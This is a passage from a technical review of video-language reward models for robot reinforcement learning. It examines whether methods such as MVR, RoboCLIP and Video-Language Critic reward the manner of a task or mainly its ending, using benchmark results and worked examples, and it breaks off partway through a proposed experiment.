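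However, averaging relevance over states discards their order, just as averaging frame embeddings does. If A is a state with the left leg forward and B is one with the right leg forward, the sequences A, B, A, B and A, A, B, B have the same average relevance, (f(A) + f(B))/2. The network therefore cannot learn to score them differently, even if ViCLIP scores the first much higher because the legs alternate. It may still detect movement at a given instant, because HumanoidBench's states include joint velocities as well as positions.

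To compute the reward, MVR compares the agent's current state with states s′ from the ten sequences that have scored highest so far:

r(s) = task reward + w × average over s′ of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

The second term always increases with f(s), so by itself it still gives the most reward for staying in the single most relevant state. The logarithm weakens this incentive. If the comparison states have a relevance of 0, raising the agent's relevance from −1 to 0 increases the term by 0.62, but raising it from 0 to 1 adds only 0.38. The task reward also discourages standing still, because the humanoid gets it for moving forward.

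The video term never reaches zero, although Luo and colleagues describe it as vanishing once the agent's states resemble the best ones. Two equally relevant states give log σ(0) = −0.69, and because relevance lies between −1 and 1, the term never gets closer to zero than −0.13. Its influence can still fade, because a term that is nearly the same in every state has little effect on which states the agent prefers. On a task where the humanoid has to sit on a movable chair, the term's average size near the end of successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training.

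### What MVR gains, and from what

The HumanoidBench experiments used three seeds per method, and the maximum return is 1,000. All methods in the table received the task reward. "Image scoring" is a version of VLM-RM, and "RoboCLIP's scheme" gives one video score at the end of each episode.

| Task | Task reward only | MVR | RoboCLIP's scheme | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 749 ± 57 | 501 ± 180 | 15 ± 1 |
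| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 927 ± 2 | 737 ± 195 | 535 ± 355 |
| Slopes | 515 ± 106 | 735 ± 143 | 494 ± 22 | 163 ± 41 |
| Stairs | 283 ± 121 | 209 ± 166 | 211 ± 56 | 45 ± 4 |
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 919 ± 29 | 850 ± 109 | 729 ± 102 |
| Balance on a board | 257 ± 54 | 300 ± 58 | 216 ± 18 | 654 ± 335 |

Image scoring did much worse than the task reward alone at running, slopes and stairs, but better at standing and balancing. This is to be expected if scoring single images rewards holding a pose, and it is the best training evidence that image rewards interfere with movement.

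The difference between 749 and 15 is much too large to attribute to video alone, though. Training on the task reward alone scored 648, so the image score must have overwhelmed the task reward. This could happen if a frozen pose earned a high image score, or if the image score had too much weight. Luo and colleagues chose MVR's weight w for each task from three values, and the best value varied between tasks. Unlike MVR, their version of VLM-RM learns the image scores directly, without paired comparisons, and doesn't compare the agent's state with the best earlier ones.

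One variant of MVR changes only how it computes scores, using CLIP on single images instead of ViCLIP on video. It performed less consistently than the full method, which is evidence that the video model helps, although ViCLIP and CLIP also differ in their training data.

If MVR worked mainly by capturing movement, its advantage should be largest on tasks that consist of movement. It scored an average of 166 points more than the task reward alone on the four tasks Luo and colleagues call dynamic, and 134 points more on the five static ones. That difference is negligible with only three seeds, and MVR helped the humanoid more with standing still than with running.

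Several choices unrelated to video versus images affected running at least as much as adding MVR did:

- With a single camera behind or in front of the robot or at its side, MVR's return on running ranged from 568 to 875, depending on the direction.
- A smaller version of ViCLIP lowered the return to 517 ± 383.
- With a different learning algorithm, SAC, MVR scored 280, while the task reward alone scored 299.

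Luo and colleagues also give a second figure for MVR on running, 581 ± 210, in a comparison with RoboCLIP's original code. That is lower than the 648 for the task reward alone, so it is unclear whether MVR helps or hurts performance on running.

With S3D, the original RoboCLIP code scored 8 on running. When Luo and colleagues replaced ViCLIP with S3D in MVR, the return was 794. Since S3D was part of both a nearly useless training set-up and one of the best, a final return is weak evidence of what the video network itself captures.

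MVR's video score helped improve behaviour that another reward had already made possible, but it could not replace the task reward. Without the task reward, returns stayed below 10 on all four tasks tested, including standing.

Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the plain average over states with attention, so that some states would count for more. The return on running fell from 749 to 520 ± 366, while standing and sitting improved slightly. This experiment doesn't test whether using the sequence of states is harmful, because the attention network computes each weight from one state at a time. Shuffling the states would shuffle their weights too and leave the result unchanged.

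On ten Meta-World tasks, where success depends largely on the end state, the methods' success rates were much closer. With five seeds, they averaged 44% for the task reward alone, 47% with image scoring, 51% with RoboCLIP's scheme and 54% with MVR.

### Rewarding the direction of change

A reward can depend on order without a video model, by comparing the current image with an earlier one. *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning* (Lundgren, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared such a reward with one based only on the current image. Both use LIV to turn images into embeddings, and both add small networks that continue to learn during training.

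The position reward, taken from an existing method, FuRL, measures how well the current image matches a description of the goal. The direction reward also uses the change in the image embedding over the last k steps, s_t − s_(t−k), and compares it with the difference between two texts, such as "open a door" and "closed door".

For successful attempts, training raises the reward for the change that occurred and lowers it for the opposite change. Swapping the two images produces that opposite change, s_(t−k) − s_t, so training makes the direction reward sensitive to order over short intervals.

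Lundgren trained agents on six Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing a puck, with four seeds per method. Each agent started with 50 recordings of successful attempts, and the objects began in the same positions every time. Nearly all agents eventually succeeded almost every time, so the table shows the average success rate over 150 episodes at an earlier cut-off of 200 to 1,000 episodes, depending on the task.

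| Reward added to the success signal | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| Position | 63.8% |
| Direction, based on the change alone | 61.2% |
| Direction, based on the change and the current image | 78.1% |
| Position and direction together | 80.0% |

Although the third row includes a very small position reward, the change alone was no better than position. The improvement came from combining the change with the current image. This makes sense because the right direction depends on where the arm is. For example, moving left helps only when the handle is to the left of the arm.

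The benefit also varied by task. The success rate for opening a drawer was 77.7% with the stronger version of the direction reward, compared with 56.2% with the position reward. For pushing a puck, the direction reward did slightly worse, at 51.3% compared with 56.5%.

This is the clearest case in which adding short-term order to a reward made training faster, but the two rewards also have different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The position reward has to increase steadily over a whole successful attempt, whereas the direction reward only has to separate good changes from bad ones at each point. Lundgren suggests that this simpler objective may explain part of the faster learning.

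The set-up also suits the direction reward, because an agent with 50 recorded successes and objects in fixed positions can do well by retracing earlier movements. Without those recordings, agents took an average of 464 episodes to first succeed with both rewards, compared with 349 with only the position reward. Results varied so much between seeds that this difference may be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the direction reward helps an agent discover a solution.

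### Why these measures miss manner

None of these experiments measured how well the agents carried out their tasks. If one agent learned from a video reward to close a drawer gently and another learned from an image reward to slam it, Meta-World would score both as complete successes, and the experiment would show no benefit from video.

The agent that slams the drawer could even score better on measures of learning speed, if slamming is easier to learn. Alakuijala and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that agents can do the task faster than in the demonstrations. That is reasonable when only the result matters, but a designer who wants the drawer closed gently would consider the extra speed a failure.

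Lundgren's direction reward rescales the change between two image embeddings to a length of 1 before using it. If gently pushing a drawer shifts the embedding by 0.1 and slamming it shifts the embedding by 0.5 in the same direction, both become the same vector. The reward can distinguish opening from closing, but the rescaling removes the most obvious sign of how fast the drawer is moving.

The humanoid results are similarly ambiguous, since a return of 749 instead of 648 could mean that the robot runs with a better gait or that it falls less often. Luo and colleagues come closest to examining quality in their analysis of sitting. MVR gave low rewards to a robot that was perched on the edge of the chair, leaning against it or sitting on one of its legs, although the task reward was high because the robot was close to the chair. These distinctions are useful, but each is visible in a single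 frame.

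## Text descriptions against demonstrations

Most of the agents in these training experiments learned from a sentence that named an action or a result but didn't say how to perform the task. RoboCLIP can also compare the agent's video with a demonstration, which shows the whole process. If a video-language reward responds to how a task is performed only when it has a demonstration, someone has to film the desired behaviour first, and designers lose much of the convenience of specifying tasks in words.

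### What a sentence omits and a video adds

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first represents whether a drawer closes, and the second represents how it closes, with positive values for a gentle push and negative values for a slam. A video of a gentle push has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a video of a slam has (0.8, −0.6). The sentence "robot closing green drawer" fits both videos, so let its embedding be (1, 0). Its dot product with either video's embedding is 0.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer a gentle push to a slam.

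Contrastive training tends to put the sentence in this neutral position. If the same caption appears with videos of gentle closings and slams, giving the caption a positive second number would improve its match with the gentle videos and worsen its match with the slams. Adding "gently" to the sentence helps only if the training captions used such words often enough for the model to link them to a visible difference.

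If we replace the sentence with a demonstration of a gentle push, another gentle push scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00, and a slam scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The reward then favors the right manner without anyone having to describe it, provided the video encoder represents manner at all.

The calculation is the same if the second number records something accidental, such as a flourish of the wrist or the angle of the light. A single demonstration doesn't show which of its features the designer cares about. Alakuijala and colleagues prefer language partly because goal images and demonstration videos typically specify irrelevant details such as the background, while a sentence can be as vague or precise as the task requires.

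### The arc and the twirl

RoboCLIP's strongest evidence that a video reward can teach a way of moving comes from Franka Kitchen, where Sontakke and colleagues specified each task with one video of the robot doing it. In the sliding cabinet video, the arm swings in a wide arc. The trained policy swung similarly, missed the cabinet on the first pass, then adjusted and reached the handle. In the hinged cabinet video, the robot twirls its wrist. The policy also twirled the wrist, but it missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

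The twirl is the more telling of the two, since a swing may just be a natural way to reach a sliding door. A reward that depended only on whether the door was open would give the agent no particular reason to twirl. However, the policy did use the twirl to push the door open, so the agent could have found the trick by trial and error. Picking the best version of each policy by its task reward would also favour one whose twirl happened to work. (Outside a simulator, Sontakke and colleagues note, a person would have to monitor the agent's progress instead.)

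All of this evidence is qualitative and covers two tasks. It compares still frames from the demonstrations with still frames from the policies. Sontakke and colleagues do not measure how closely the movements match, count how many training runs produced them, or show what a policy does in the same kitchen without the video.

Another possible explanation is that the network compares only still images. The demonstration and the agent's videos show the same kitchen and the same arm, so such a network would find two videos more alike when the arm passed through the same positions with its wrist at the same angles. An arm that passes through those positions in turn will appear to copy the arc or the twirl.

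But a still-image scorer that averages frame embeddings and compares the averages with a dot product should reward holding the demonstration's most common pose more than copying the demonstration. Suppose two thirds of the demonstration's frames show the arm stretched out, with embedding (1, 0), and one third show the wrist turned, with embedding (0, 1). The average is (0.67, 0.33). An agent that copies the demonstration exactly has the same average and scores 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.56. An agent that keeps its arm stretched out throughout scores 0.67.

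S3D also averages, but over video segments that can each capture movement, so it could reward twirling where a still-image scorer would reward a frozen pose. This is some evidence that the reward captures motion, but it isn't decisive, because training often stops short of the highest-scoring behaviour and the arm has to move anyway to match the frames that show an open cabinet.

### The control with random weights

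In one of RoboCLIP's control experiments, Sontakke and colleagues replaced the pretrained S3D with a randomly weighted copy, again using a video from the kitchen as the demonstration. This network has learned nothing about actions, but it can still measure how similar two videos are. If R is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, where k is the number of rows, then the average of (Rx) · (Ry) over all such matrices is exactly x · y. A random layer therefore roughly preserves how similar two inputs are. S3D has many layers and is not linear, but even an untrained S3D gives nearly the same output for two nearly identical videos.

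If agents rewarded by the random network also copied the twirl, the explanation would be similarity between videos of the same scene rather than S3D's training on human activities. Sontakke and colleagues do not discuss the control's result in their text. They chart it as task reward, which in this kitchen does not depend on how the arm moves. The control can therefore show whether pretraining helps an agent move the object, but not whether it made the agent twirl.

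Even a clear advantage for the pretrained network would not rule out the rival explanation, because training may have made S3D better at recognising arm positions. The random network can still respond to motion, since its filters span several frames. A more direct test would use two demonstrations of the same task, one with the twirl and one without, and check whether the resulting policies differ in the same way.

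### More demonstrations, and other people's

Agents did worse with several demonstrations than with one. The likely reason lies in how RoboCLIP combines them. With n demonstrations, the average score is

(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ · z_v) = ((1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ) · z_v

so the agent is in effect trying to match a single average embedding. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that this average may not correspond to any successful attempt. In the example with the drawer, the average of the gentle push and the slam is (0.8, 0). A perfect copy of either demonstration scores 0.64, but an episode with the embedding (1, 0), which resembles neither in manner, scores 0.80. Scoring the agent against each demonstration separately and keeping the highest score would avoid this: a perfect copy would get 1.00 and the in-between episode 0.80.

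Averaging demonstrations is harmful when they differ in what the agent should copy. If every demonstration shows a gentle push but the lighting and starting positions vary, the average keeps the gentleness and reduces the effect of those variations.

The drop in performance with several demonstrations is also weak evidence that S3D's embeddings reflect the route or the arm's position, not only how a video ends. If they reflected only the ending, demonstrations with the same ending would have almost the same embedding, and averaging them would change little. However, chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop.

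Demonstrations can also come from outside the robot's environment. For three Meta-World tasks, Sontakke and colleagues used stock animations of a hand pushing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. Before any training on the task reward, agents trained with these videos did two to three times as well as those trained with GAIL and AIRL, two imitation methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL had received an expert's recording of the true states, so a demonstration of the whole process isn't enough if the method needs many examples.

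An animated hand looks little like a robot arm, so similar arm positions cannot explain these results. Similar objects still could, because the simulator's button is also red and its drawer also green. Sontakke and colleagues also do not report that any agent copied how a human or animated hand performed the task. Their evidence that agents copy how a task is performed comes from videos of the same scene, where visual similarity is the obvious alternative explanation.

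The drawer-closing experiment, in which Sontakke and colleagues edited a button-pushing video with words, comes closest to comparing text with a demonstration on one task. Before any training on the task reward, the agent that learned from the edited video did better than both the agent that learned from the sentence alone and the one trained on the simulator's own detailed reward. The video may have contributed the pushing motion, the look of the robot and its table (which no sentence in S3D's training described), or both. Repeating the experiment with a video of the same arm doing something other than pushing would separate these possibilities.

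Text descriptions and videos from elsewhere were not enough for harder tasks. When pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the agent sometimes approached the object but didn't finish the task. Sontakke and colleagues then gave the agent one robot demonstration that included both observations and actions, and the reward it earned rose by about 200%. The agent learned the missing part of the process directly from the recorded actions, which specify what to do at each step, rather than from a video-language score.

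### RoboCLIP with text alone

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the text version of RoboCLIP on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The prompts followed the original format, such as "robot opening green drawer". RoboCLIP did poorly on all three tasks over five seeds, though the paper shows this in learning curves and does not print success rates. In tests by Alakuijala and colleagues, even a text-prompted RoboCLIP further trained on Meta-World videos did only slightly better than a success signal alone.

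Wang and colleagues see their result as consistent with the original paper, on the grounds that RoboCLIP works best with video demonstrations. The original experiments offer little support for comparing text with video, because they mostly used text in Meta-World and video in the kitchen. In those experiments, text was enough for closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. Opening a drawer is harder, since the arm has to catch the handle and pull. The two teams also used different learning algorithms. These differences may explain why text failed in one study and worked in the other as much as anything missing from the description does.

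Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded using text and no video. It shows a general vision-language model two images from the agent's experience, asks which better achieves the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. For the Meta-World tasks, the researchers made the robot transparent in the images so that the model would focus on the object. The reward therefore could not depend on how the arm moved, but the method still beat RoboCLIP on all three tasks. On these tasks, at least, a reward does not need information about how the task is performed.

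Leaving the process open can even help. At sweeping the cube into the hole, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on comparisons derived from the benchmark's hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because that reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require. Their sentence specified only a smaller distance between the cube and the hole.

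In one task, the text specified how the agent should act, telling it to move a container of water close to a target "without causing too many water droplets to spill". The trained agent spilled none, while agents trained with the competing rewards either didn't move the container or spilled a lot. The text was enough here, probably because spilled water, unlike the slamming of a drawer, is visible in a still image.

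### Words for the order of events

Language can also specify a sequence. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to put a coffee cup in the sink, turn the water on and off, and pick the cup up again. The robot ends up holding the cup whether or not it ran the water. RoboCLIP's text encoder ignores word order, so it would encode this instruction the same way as one with the same words in a different order.

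The evaluator ALVA gives a general vision-language model the video frames, the instruction and the commands the agent executed. The model first summarizes what changed from frame to frame. A second query, which includes the summary and the instruction but no images, produces a score from 0 for no progress to 3 for completion. The agent receives this score as its reward at the end of the episode. In simulated households, ALVA's score worked better as a reward than the image and embedding methods tested alongside it.

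Some of ALVA's information about the process comes from the command list, and a model given "turn on tap" in the list doesn't need to detect that action in the video. The scale also measures only progress. Kim and colleagues point out that different strategies can lead to the same completed state, so every strategy that completes the instruction should earn a 3.

### Where later methods get their demonstrations

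Methods that take a sentence when used still rely on earlier recordings of behaviour. Video-Language Critic needs no video of the new task, but it learned from videos of other tasks. One version trained on 40 successful videos for each of Meta-World's 50 tasks, 2,000 in all, and 1,600 failures. Another trained on 698,000 real-robot episodes with language descriptions from the Open X-Embodiment collection. Only 0.33% of those videos show the model of robot that Meta-World simulates.

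Alakuijala and colleagues say they aim to separate what to accomplish from how to accomplish it. The critic learns what to accomplish from videos of many robots, and each robot then learns how to do it by trial and error. This division makes sense when robots have different bodies, because a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another. The designers therefore never intended the critic's score to convey how a demonstrator performed the task.

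MineCLIP's demonstrations are videos that Minecraft players post online. Fan and colleagues drew 640,000 pairs of clips and transcripts from a collection of more than 730,000 narrated videos, or 33 years of footage. Agents rewarded by the original CLIP, which was not trained on these videos, never succeeded at any of the eight tasks whose success the game can check. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones for CLIP to give useful scores. If so, the videos may have taught the model more about what a Minecraft cow looks like than about how people hunt one.

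The MineCLIP agent also makes its own demonstrations. It stores runs that earn high MineCLIP rewards and alternates between ordinary reinforcement learning and imitating those runs. MVR does something similar inside the reward, using the agent's ten best-scoring sequences as a reference set. When Luo and colleagues removed this set and rewarded relevance directly, performance fell on three tasks. The set requires no human effort, but it can only contain behaviour that the agent has already produced, so it won't include a smooth gait unless the humanoid has managed one.

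Demonstrations can also enter through the policy. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called DECKARD to craft items in Minecraft, using MineCLIP's text score as part of the reward. The agent received a reward of 1 for obtaining the item, and a reward based on the MineCLIP score only when that score reached a new high for the episode. Its initial policy was VPT, which had learned to play by imitating videos of people. During training, a penalty that faded over time discouraged the agent from moving too far from VPT's behaviour.

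Nottingham and colleagues chose VPT because it made training faster and more stable than starting from scratch, and because it explores more thoroughly than an agent that acts at random. But VPT was trained to imitate human players, so the final policy may move much as a human does even if the reward ignores how the task is performed. This makes it harder to tell from the agent's movement what a video-language reward captures.

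| Method | How the designer states the task | Recorded behaviour it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP with text | A sentence | S3D's narrated videos of people |
| RoboCLIP with video | One demonstration | The same videos, plus the demonstration |
| MineCLIP | A sentence | 640,000 clips of narrated Minecraft play |
| Video-Language Critic | A sentence | 2,000 successes and 1,600 failures, or 698,000 robot episodes |
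| MVR | A sentence and a task reward | ViCLIP's training videos, plus the agent's own ten best attempts |
| DECKARD | A sentence and a success signal | MineCLIP's clips, plus videos of human play for the initial policy |

### Turning text into video, and demonstrations into text

A designer could also write a sentence and have a network produce the demonstration, so that nobody has to film the task. *TeViR* (2025) uses a text-to-video model to generate a whole expert attempt from a description and builds the reward on the generated video. But the sentence is still vague about manner, so whether the generated robot closes the drawer gently depends on the generator and its training videos. An agent that copied the video closely would also copy the robot's manner, even though the designer didn't specify it.

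Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, instead uses three to ten demonstrations to improve the sentence that describes the task. With the official task descriptions, a general vision-language model often marked the task as complete too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut it had to fit onto a peg. An agent trained on those judgements earned increasing reward without ever completing the task.

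To correct this, the researchers cut each demonstration into every possible opening segment, so that a demonstration of 100 steps becomes 100 clips, and a person labels whether the task is complete in each. A second model reads the current instruction along with examples of the mistakes it causes, then proposes a new wording. The researchers keep the new wording if it raises

(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly)

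The small weight reflects the researchers' view that false successes do the most harm, but it can also favor a worse wording. A wording that leads the model to call every clip unfinished scores 1.00, while one that is right about 98% of unfinished clips and all finished ones scores 0.99. The search rarely recovers from the first kind of wording, so the researchers run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result. They report that the rewritten instructions improved learning in simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

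This is a practical way to make text more precise about success, but the text can retain little about how the demonstrator performed the task, because the labels record only whether the task is complete. A demonstration in which the robot slams a drawer and one in which it eases the drawer shut both switch from 0 to 1 when the drawer closes, so adding "gently" to the instruction would not improve the instruction's score. The demonstrations still influence how the robot moves, because both learning algorithms in the experiments reuse them. One begins by imitating them, and the other draws half of each training batch from them.

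## How much of the score comes from the ending

A demonstration shows every moment of a task, but this helps only if the score depends on moments before the last. Ending bias means that the last, visually distinctive part of a video largely determines its score. This is separate from when the agent receives the reward. RoboCLIP (Sontakke et al.) gives a single reward at the final step, computed from 32 frames spread over the whole episode. The delay makes learning harder, because the agent can't tell which of its actions earned the reward, but it doesn't give the final frames more weight.

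The final frames can get more weight if the training target makes the score highest at the end of every successful video, or if the task description names a result. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) separates tasks defined by a single successful state from tasks defined by a behaviour, which a model can recognise only by considering several frames. Dependence on the ending is a fault only when the description or demonstration also specifies how the task should be performed.

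### Why the ranking term puts the peak at the end

Video-Language Critic's ranking term penalises every fall in the score as a successful video gets longer. Let R be the sum of the falls in one video. R is zero only if the score never falls, in which case the full video scores at least as high as any shorter part of it. Something similar holds when R is not quite zero. Write S_t for the score of the first t frames and S_T for that of the full video. The difference between them is the sum of the changes in between, so

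S_t − S_T = (S_t − S_(t+1)) + … + (S_(T−1) − S_T) ≤ R

If the falls in a video add up to 0.1, the final score is at most 0.1 below the peak.

Suppose a robot drops a block halfway through a demonstration, picks it up again and finishes the task. A sensible score might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 when the block drops. With the weight of 33 that Alakuijala and colleagues chose, this fall adds 9.9 to the video's loss. A model that can't match videos to captions at all has a contrastive loss of only log 32, or about 3.5, in a batch of 32. Training therefore strongly penalizes the model for lowering the score at the mishap.

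The loss does allow the score to reflect a mishap in other ways. The score could stay level during the mishap, or a clumsy success could end at 0.7 and a clean one at 0.9, because the ranking term compares a video only with shorter parts of itself. But nothing in the loss encourages this, because the clumsy and clean videos have the same caption and the contrastive part treats both as correct matches.

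### What the agent earns by arriving early

Because the agent receives this score at every step, it can raise its total reward by slamming a drawer to finish sooner, or by reaching a high-scoring state early and staying there, even if that state is not quite the goal.

In a tap-opening example from the paper, Video-Language Critic gave one step of a failed attempt 75% of the score that it gave the end of a successful one. An agent that reaches such a state early and stays there could earn more total reward than one that succeeds later. If it stays there from step 10 to step 100, it collects 0.75 × 90 = 67.5. An agent that opens the tap at step 40 and scores 1 from then on collects 60, plus whatever it earned before that.

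The simulator's success signal, which has 50 times the weight of the video score, prevents this. The second agent gets another 50 × 60 = 3,000 points and the first gets none. But the same weight means that the process has little effect on the total. If careful movement raised the video score by 0.2 at each of 100 steps, it would earn 20 points, less than half of what the agent gets for a single extra step at the goal. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried ratios of 100, 200 and 1,000 to 1, and report that these worked quite well too. That makes sense if the video score is meant to lead the agent to the goal, but with such ratios, how the agent gets there counts for little.

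An alternative is to reward changes in the score, as MineCLIP's DELTA reward and several variants tested in *TimeRewarder* (2025) do. This removes the incentive to hurry. But without discounting, the total depends even more directly on the ending, because rises and falls cancel and a drop partway through doesn't reduce the total if the score later recovers.

### When a rising score is the right one

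Alakuijala and colleagues justify the rising score by assuming that the designer ultimately wants the agent to reach a goal. The best dense reward is then the value of each state under the best policy. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%, a state n steps from the goal has value 0.99ⁿ. The value is 0.61 at fifty steps from the goal and rises to 1 at the goal.

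This defence works for a demonstration that gets closer to the goal at every step, but not for every success. If a robot drops a block when it is 10 steps from the goal and is then 40 steps away, the true value falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The ranking term penalises the score if it falls too. By contrast, if the robot knocks a glass without losing time, the value keeps rising, because the defence relies on the assumption that only the goal matters, which makes the knock irrelevant.

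Alakuijala and colleagues suggest that using the full video could let the model handle repetitive or circular movements. Suppose a robot has to stir a pot three times. A scorer that receives only the current frame must give the same score whenever the spoon returns to its starting point. If that score also never falls, it must stay constant for the whole lap, so it can't reward stirring. If the scorer instead receives the video so far, it can count laps and raise the score from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1 as the robot completes them.

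Whether 12 frames are enough depends on the number of laps. If there are three, each gets four frames, which is enough to follow the spoon. With 12 laps, there is only one frame per lap, so every frame might show the spoon in the same place, and the video would look as if nothing had moved.

The ranking term is harder to apply to walking and other motions without a natural end. The first five seconds of a good walk are as good as the first ten, so the score should stay level, which the term allows. If the walker stumbles, the score should fall, but the term discourages that. A score that rose with the length of the video would satisfy the term perfectly, and only the contrastive part could prevent this. The paper's training experiments do not test any of this, because they use Meta-World tasks in which an object or the gripper has to reach a goal.

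### What newer scorers learn to mark

Later scorers allow the score to fall, but their training labels determine whether they can penalize clumsiness in the middle of a task. The table compares *ReWiND*, *RoboReward*, *SOLE-R1* and *DenseReward* (2026), using the example of a bump that doesn't knock the gripper or the object off course.

| Scorer | What its labels record | Does the bump lower the label? |
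|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | How far into the demonstration each frame comes | No |
| RoboReward | How well the final state fits the instruction | No |
| SOLE-R1 | In simulation, distances from gripper to object and from object to goal; in real video, how far into the demonstration each frame comes | No |
| DenseReward | Progress, with drops at collisions, missed grasps and falls | Yes |

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) labels frame t of a T-frame demonstration with t/T. To include examples in which the score should fall, it also plays part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards. If a 100-frame video runs forwards to frame 60 and then back 20 frames, the labels rise to 0.60 and fall to 0.40. In such a video, a gripper that approaches a cup and then retreats looks as if it failed to grasp it.

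Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new Meta-World tasks. Rewinding raised the correlation between ReWiND's ranking and the correct one from 0.56 to 0.82. For Video-Language Critic, trained on 100 successful demonstrations, the correlation was −0.18. Zhang and colleagues take the gain from rewinding as a sign that it helps the model capture temporal information. But the three groups of attempts differ in how close the agent came to the goal, so a model that had only become better at judging end states would show the same gain.

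Because the labels always rise with time except where the researchers rewind the video, a model can also learn to predict them from a frame's position rather than its content. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame's position. When Zhang and colleagues marked every frame's position, scores followed time more closely on new demonstrations (a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but the ranking of attempts got worse (0.71 instead of 0.82). With labels like these, a high score at the end may reflect how late the final frames come as well as what they show.

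Rewinding represents lost progress, not poor execution. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe a robot that has to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the score from their version of ReWiND keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues show a different kind of failure, in which ReWiND gave a low score to a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate. They suspect the causes were the hidden sponge, the camera angle and a lack of two-armed robots in the training data. The repetitive motion may also have contributed, since the middle and end of scrubbing look alike. One example isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

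*RoboReward* ties its grades to the ending most explicitly. Neither shortening videos nor mismatching instructions, as it does, produces two videos that end the same way but differ in execution. The training data also includes human scores for real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies, and those scores may partly reflect execution.

Leaving out the shortened videos, which show unfinished tasks, raised the model's average error on the full benchmark from 0.85 to 1.08 grades, but the error on the RoboArena attempts stayed at about 0.81. The shortened videos thus helped mainly on the part of the benchmark built from altered demonstrations. A grade for the final state can still be a useful reward. In tests on a real robot, training with the larger RoboReward model raised the success rate for opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person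 supplied the reward.

*SOLE-R1* covers more of what happens in the middle of an attempt. For its simulated training videos, the researchers insert random actions into expert demonstrations and sometimes let the robot recover, so the progress labels can fall and rise again. But each label depends on distances at that moment, so once the robot has recovered, the label is the same as if nothing had gone wrong. At each step, the model receives the first frame, a window of recent frames and its previous estimate. A mishap that is no longer in the window can affect later scores only through that estimate. The researchers also found that the model sometimes missed brief events.

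Liang and colleagues' results on real attempts show the labels' influence. SOLE-R1 detected 49.2% of falls in progress, compared with 4.4% for the smaller version of RoboReward. The smaller version of RynnValue, which estimates how many seconds remain until completion, detected 50.7%. *RynnValue* (2026) warns that a model can produce a smooth curve that is insensitive to failures, and prevents its estimates from drawing on one another. However, only about 15% of the falls that SOLE-R1 and RynnValue predicted were real. These falls are also losses of progress, and a robot can be rough and still complete the task without losing any.

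DenseReward comes closest to labeling how a task is performed. It instructs the model to add a word such as "collision" when an unintended collision has just lowered the reward. A label can therefore record a mistake partway through a task, but the effect on an agent depends on how long the drop in reward lasts. Suppose a collision lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2 for five steps before it recovers. If the agent receives the score at every step, the collision lowers its total by 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. If each step in the goal state earns one point, an agent that moves carelessly and arrives more than two steps earlier still earns a higher total.

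### Direct evidence is scarce

Few researchers, if any, seem to have published a test that removes, freezes or swaps the last frames of a robot video and measures how the score changes, though such a test would be easy to run. The available evidence is indirect. LOReL's results with only the first and last frames, and the accuracy of MineCLIP's order-blind version as a judge, show that a scorer can do well without using how an attempt unfolds. They don't show how much the ending affects the score when a scorer receives the whole video.

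In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot filled a shelf with books and then knocked it over. Five of nine scorers lowered their scores, but two, PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, ended with higher scores than before the fall. This is evidence against a simple version of ending bias, because a scorer dominated by the visible end state should have given the fallen shelf a low score. A scorer that had learned to associate elapsed time with progress could raise its score instead.

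The closest controlled experiment is in *IsoVRBench*, which tests reward models for AI-generated video. In some pairs, one video has smooth motion and the other holds some of its frames, producing visible jumps. The best reward model preferred the smooth video 71.6% of the time, compared with 93% for people. In other pairs, one video is the original and the other is the same video cut into six segments and rearranged so that none stays in place. The best model preferred the original 60.8% of the time, while people always did. Neither test isolates the ending, because the held frames are spread over the whole video and rearranging the segments changes both the ending and the order.

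Removing the last frames of a video wouldn't isolate the ending's contribution to the score. A video that stops just before a drawer closes shows an unfinished task, so its score should be lower. The size of the drop is informative only when compared with the effect of an equally serious fault in the middle of the video.

For RoboCLIP, researchers could also compare the scores for the four quarters of the video, which make up the total. The comparison would be approximate, because each quarter's score can depend partly on frames from the others.

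### Crossing the process with the ending

A better test would combine a good and a bad process with a good and a bad ending. For the drawer, the instruction could be "close the drawer without hitting it". The arm either moves smoothly to the drawer (good process) or bangs against the front and backs off, leaving no mark (bad process). It then either pushes the drawer shut (good ending) or stops halfway (bad ending). The scores below are invented.

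| | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bad process | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The effect of the ending is the average difference between the columns:

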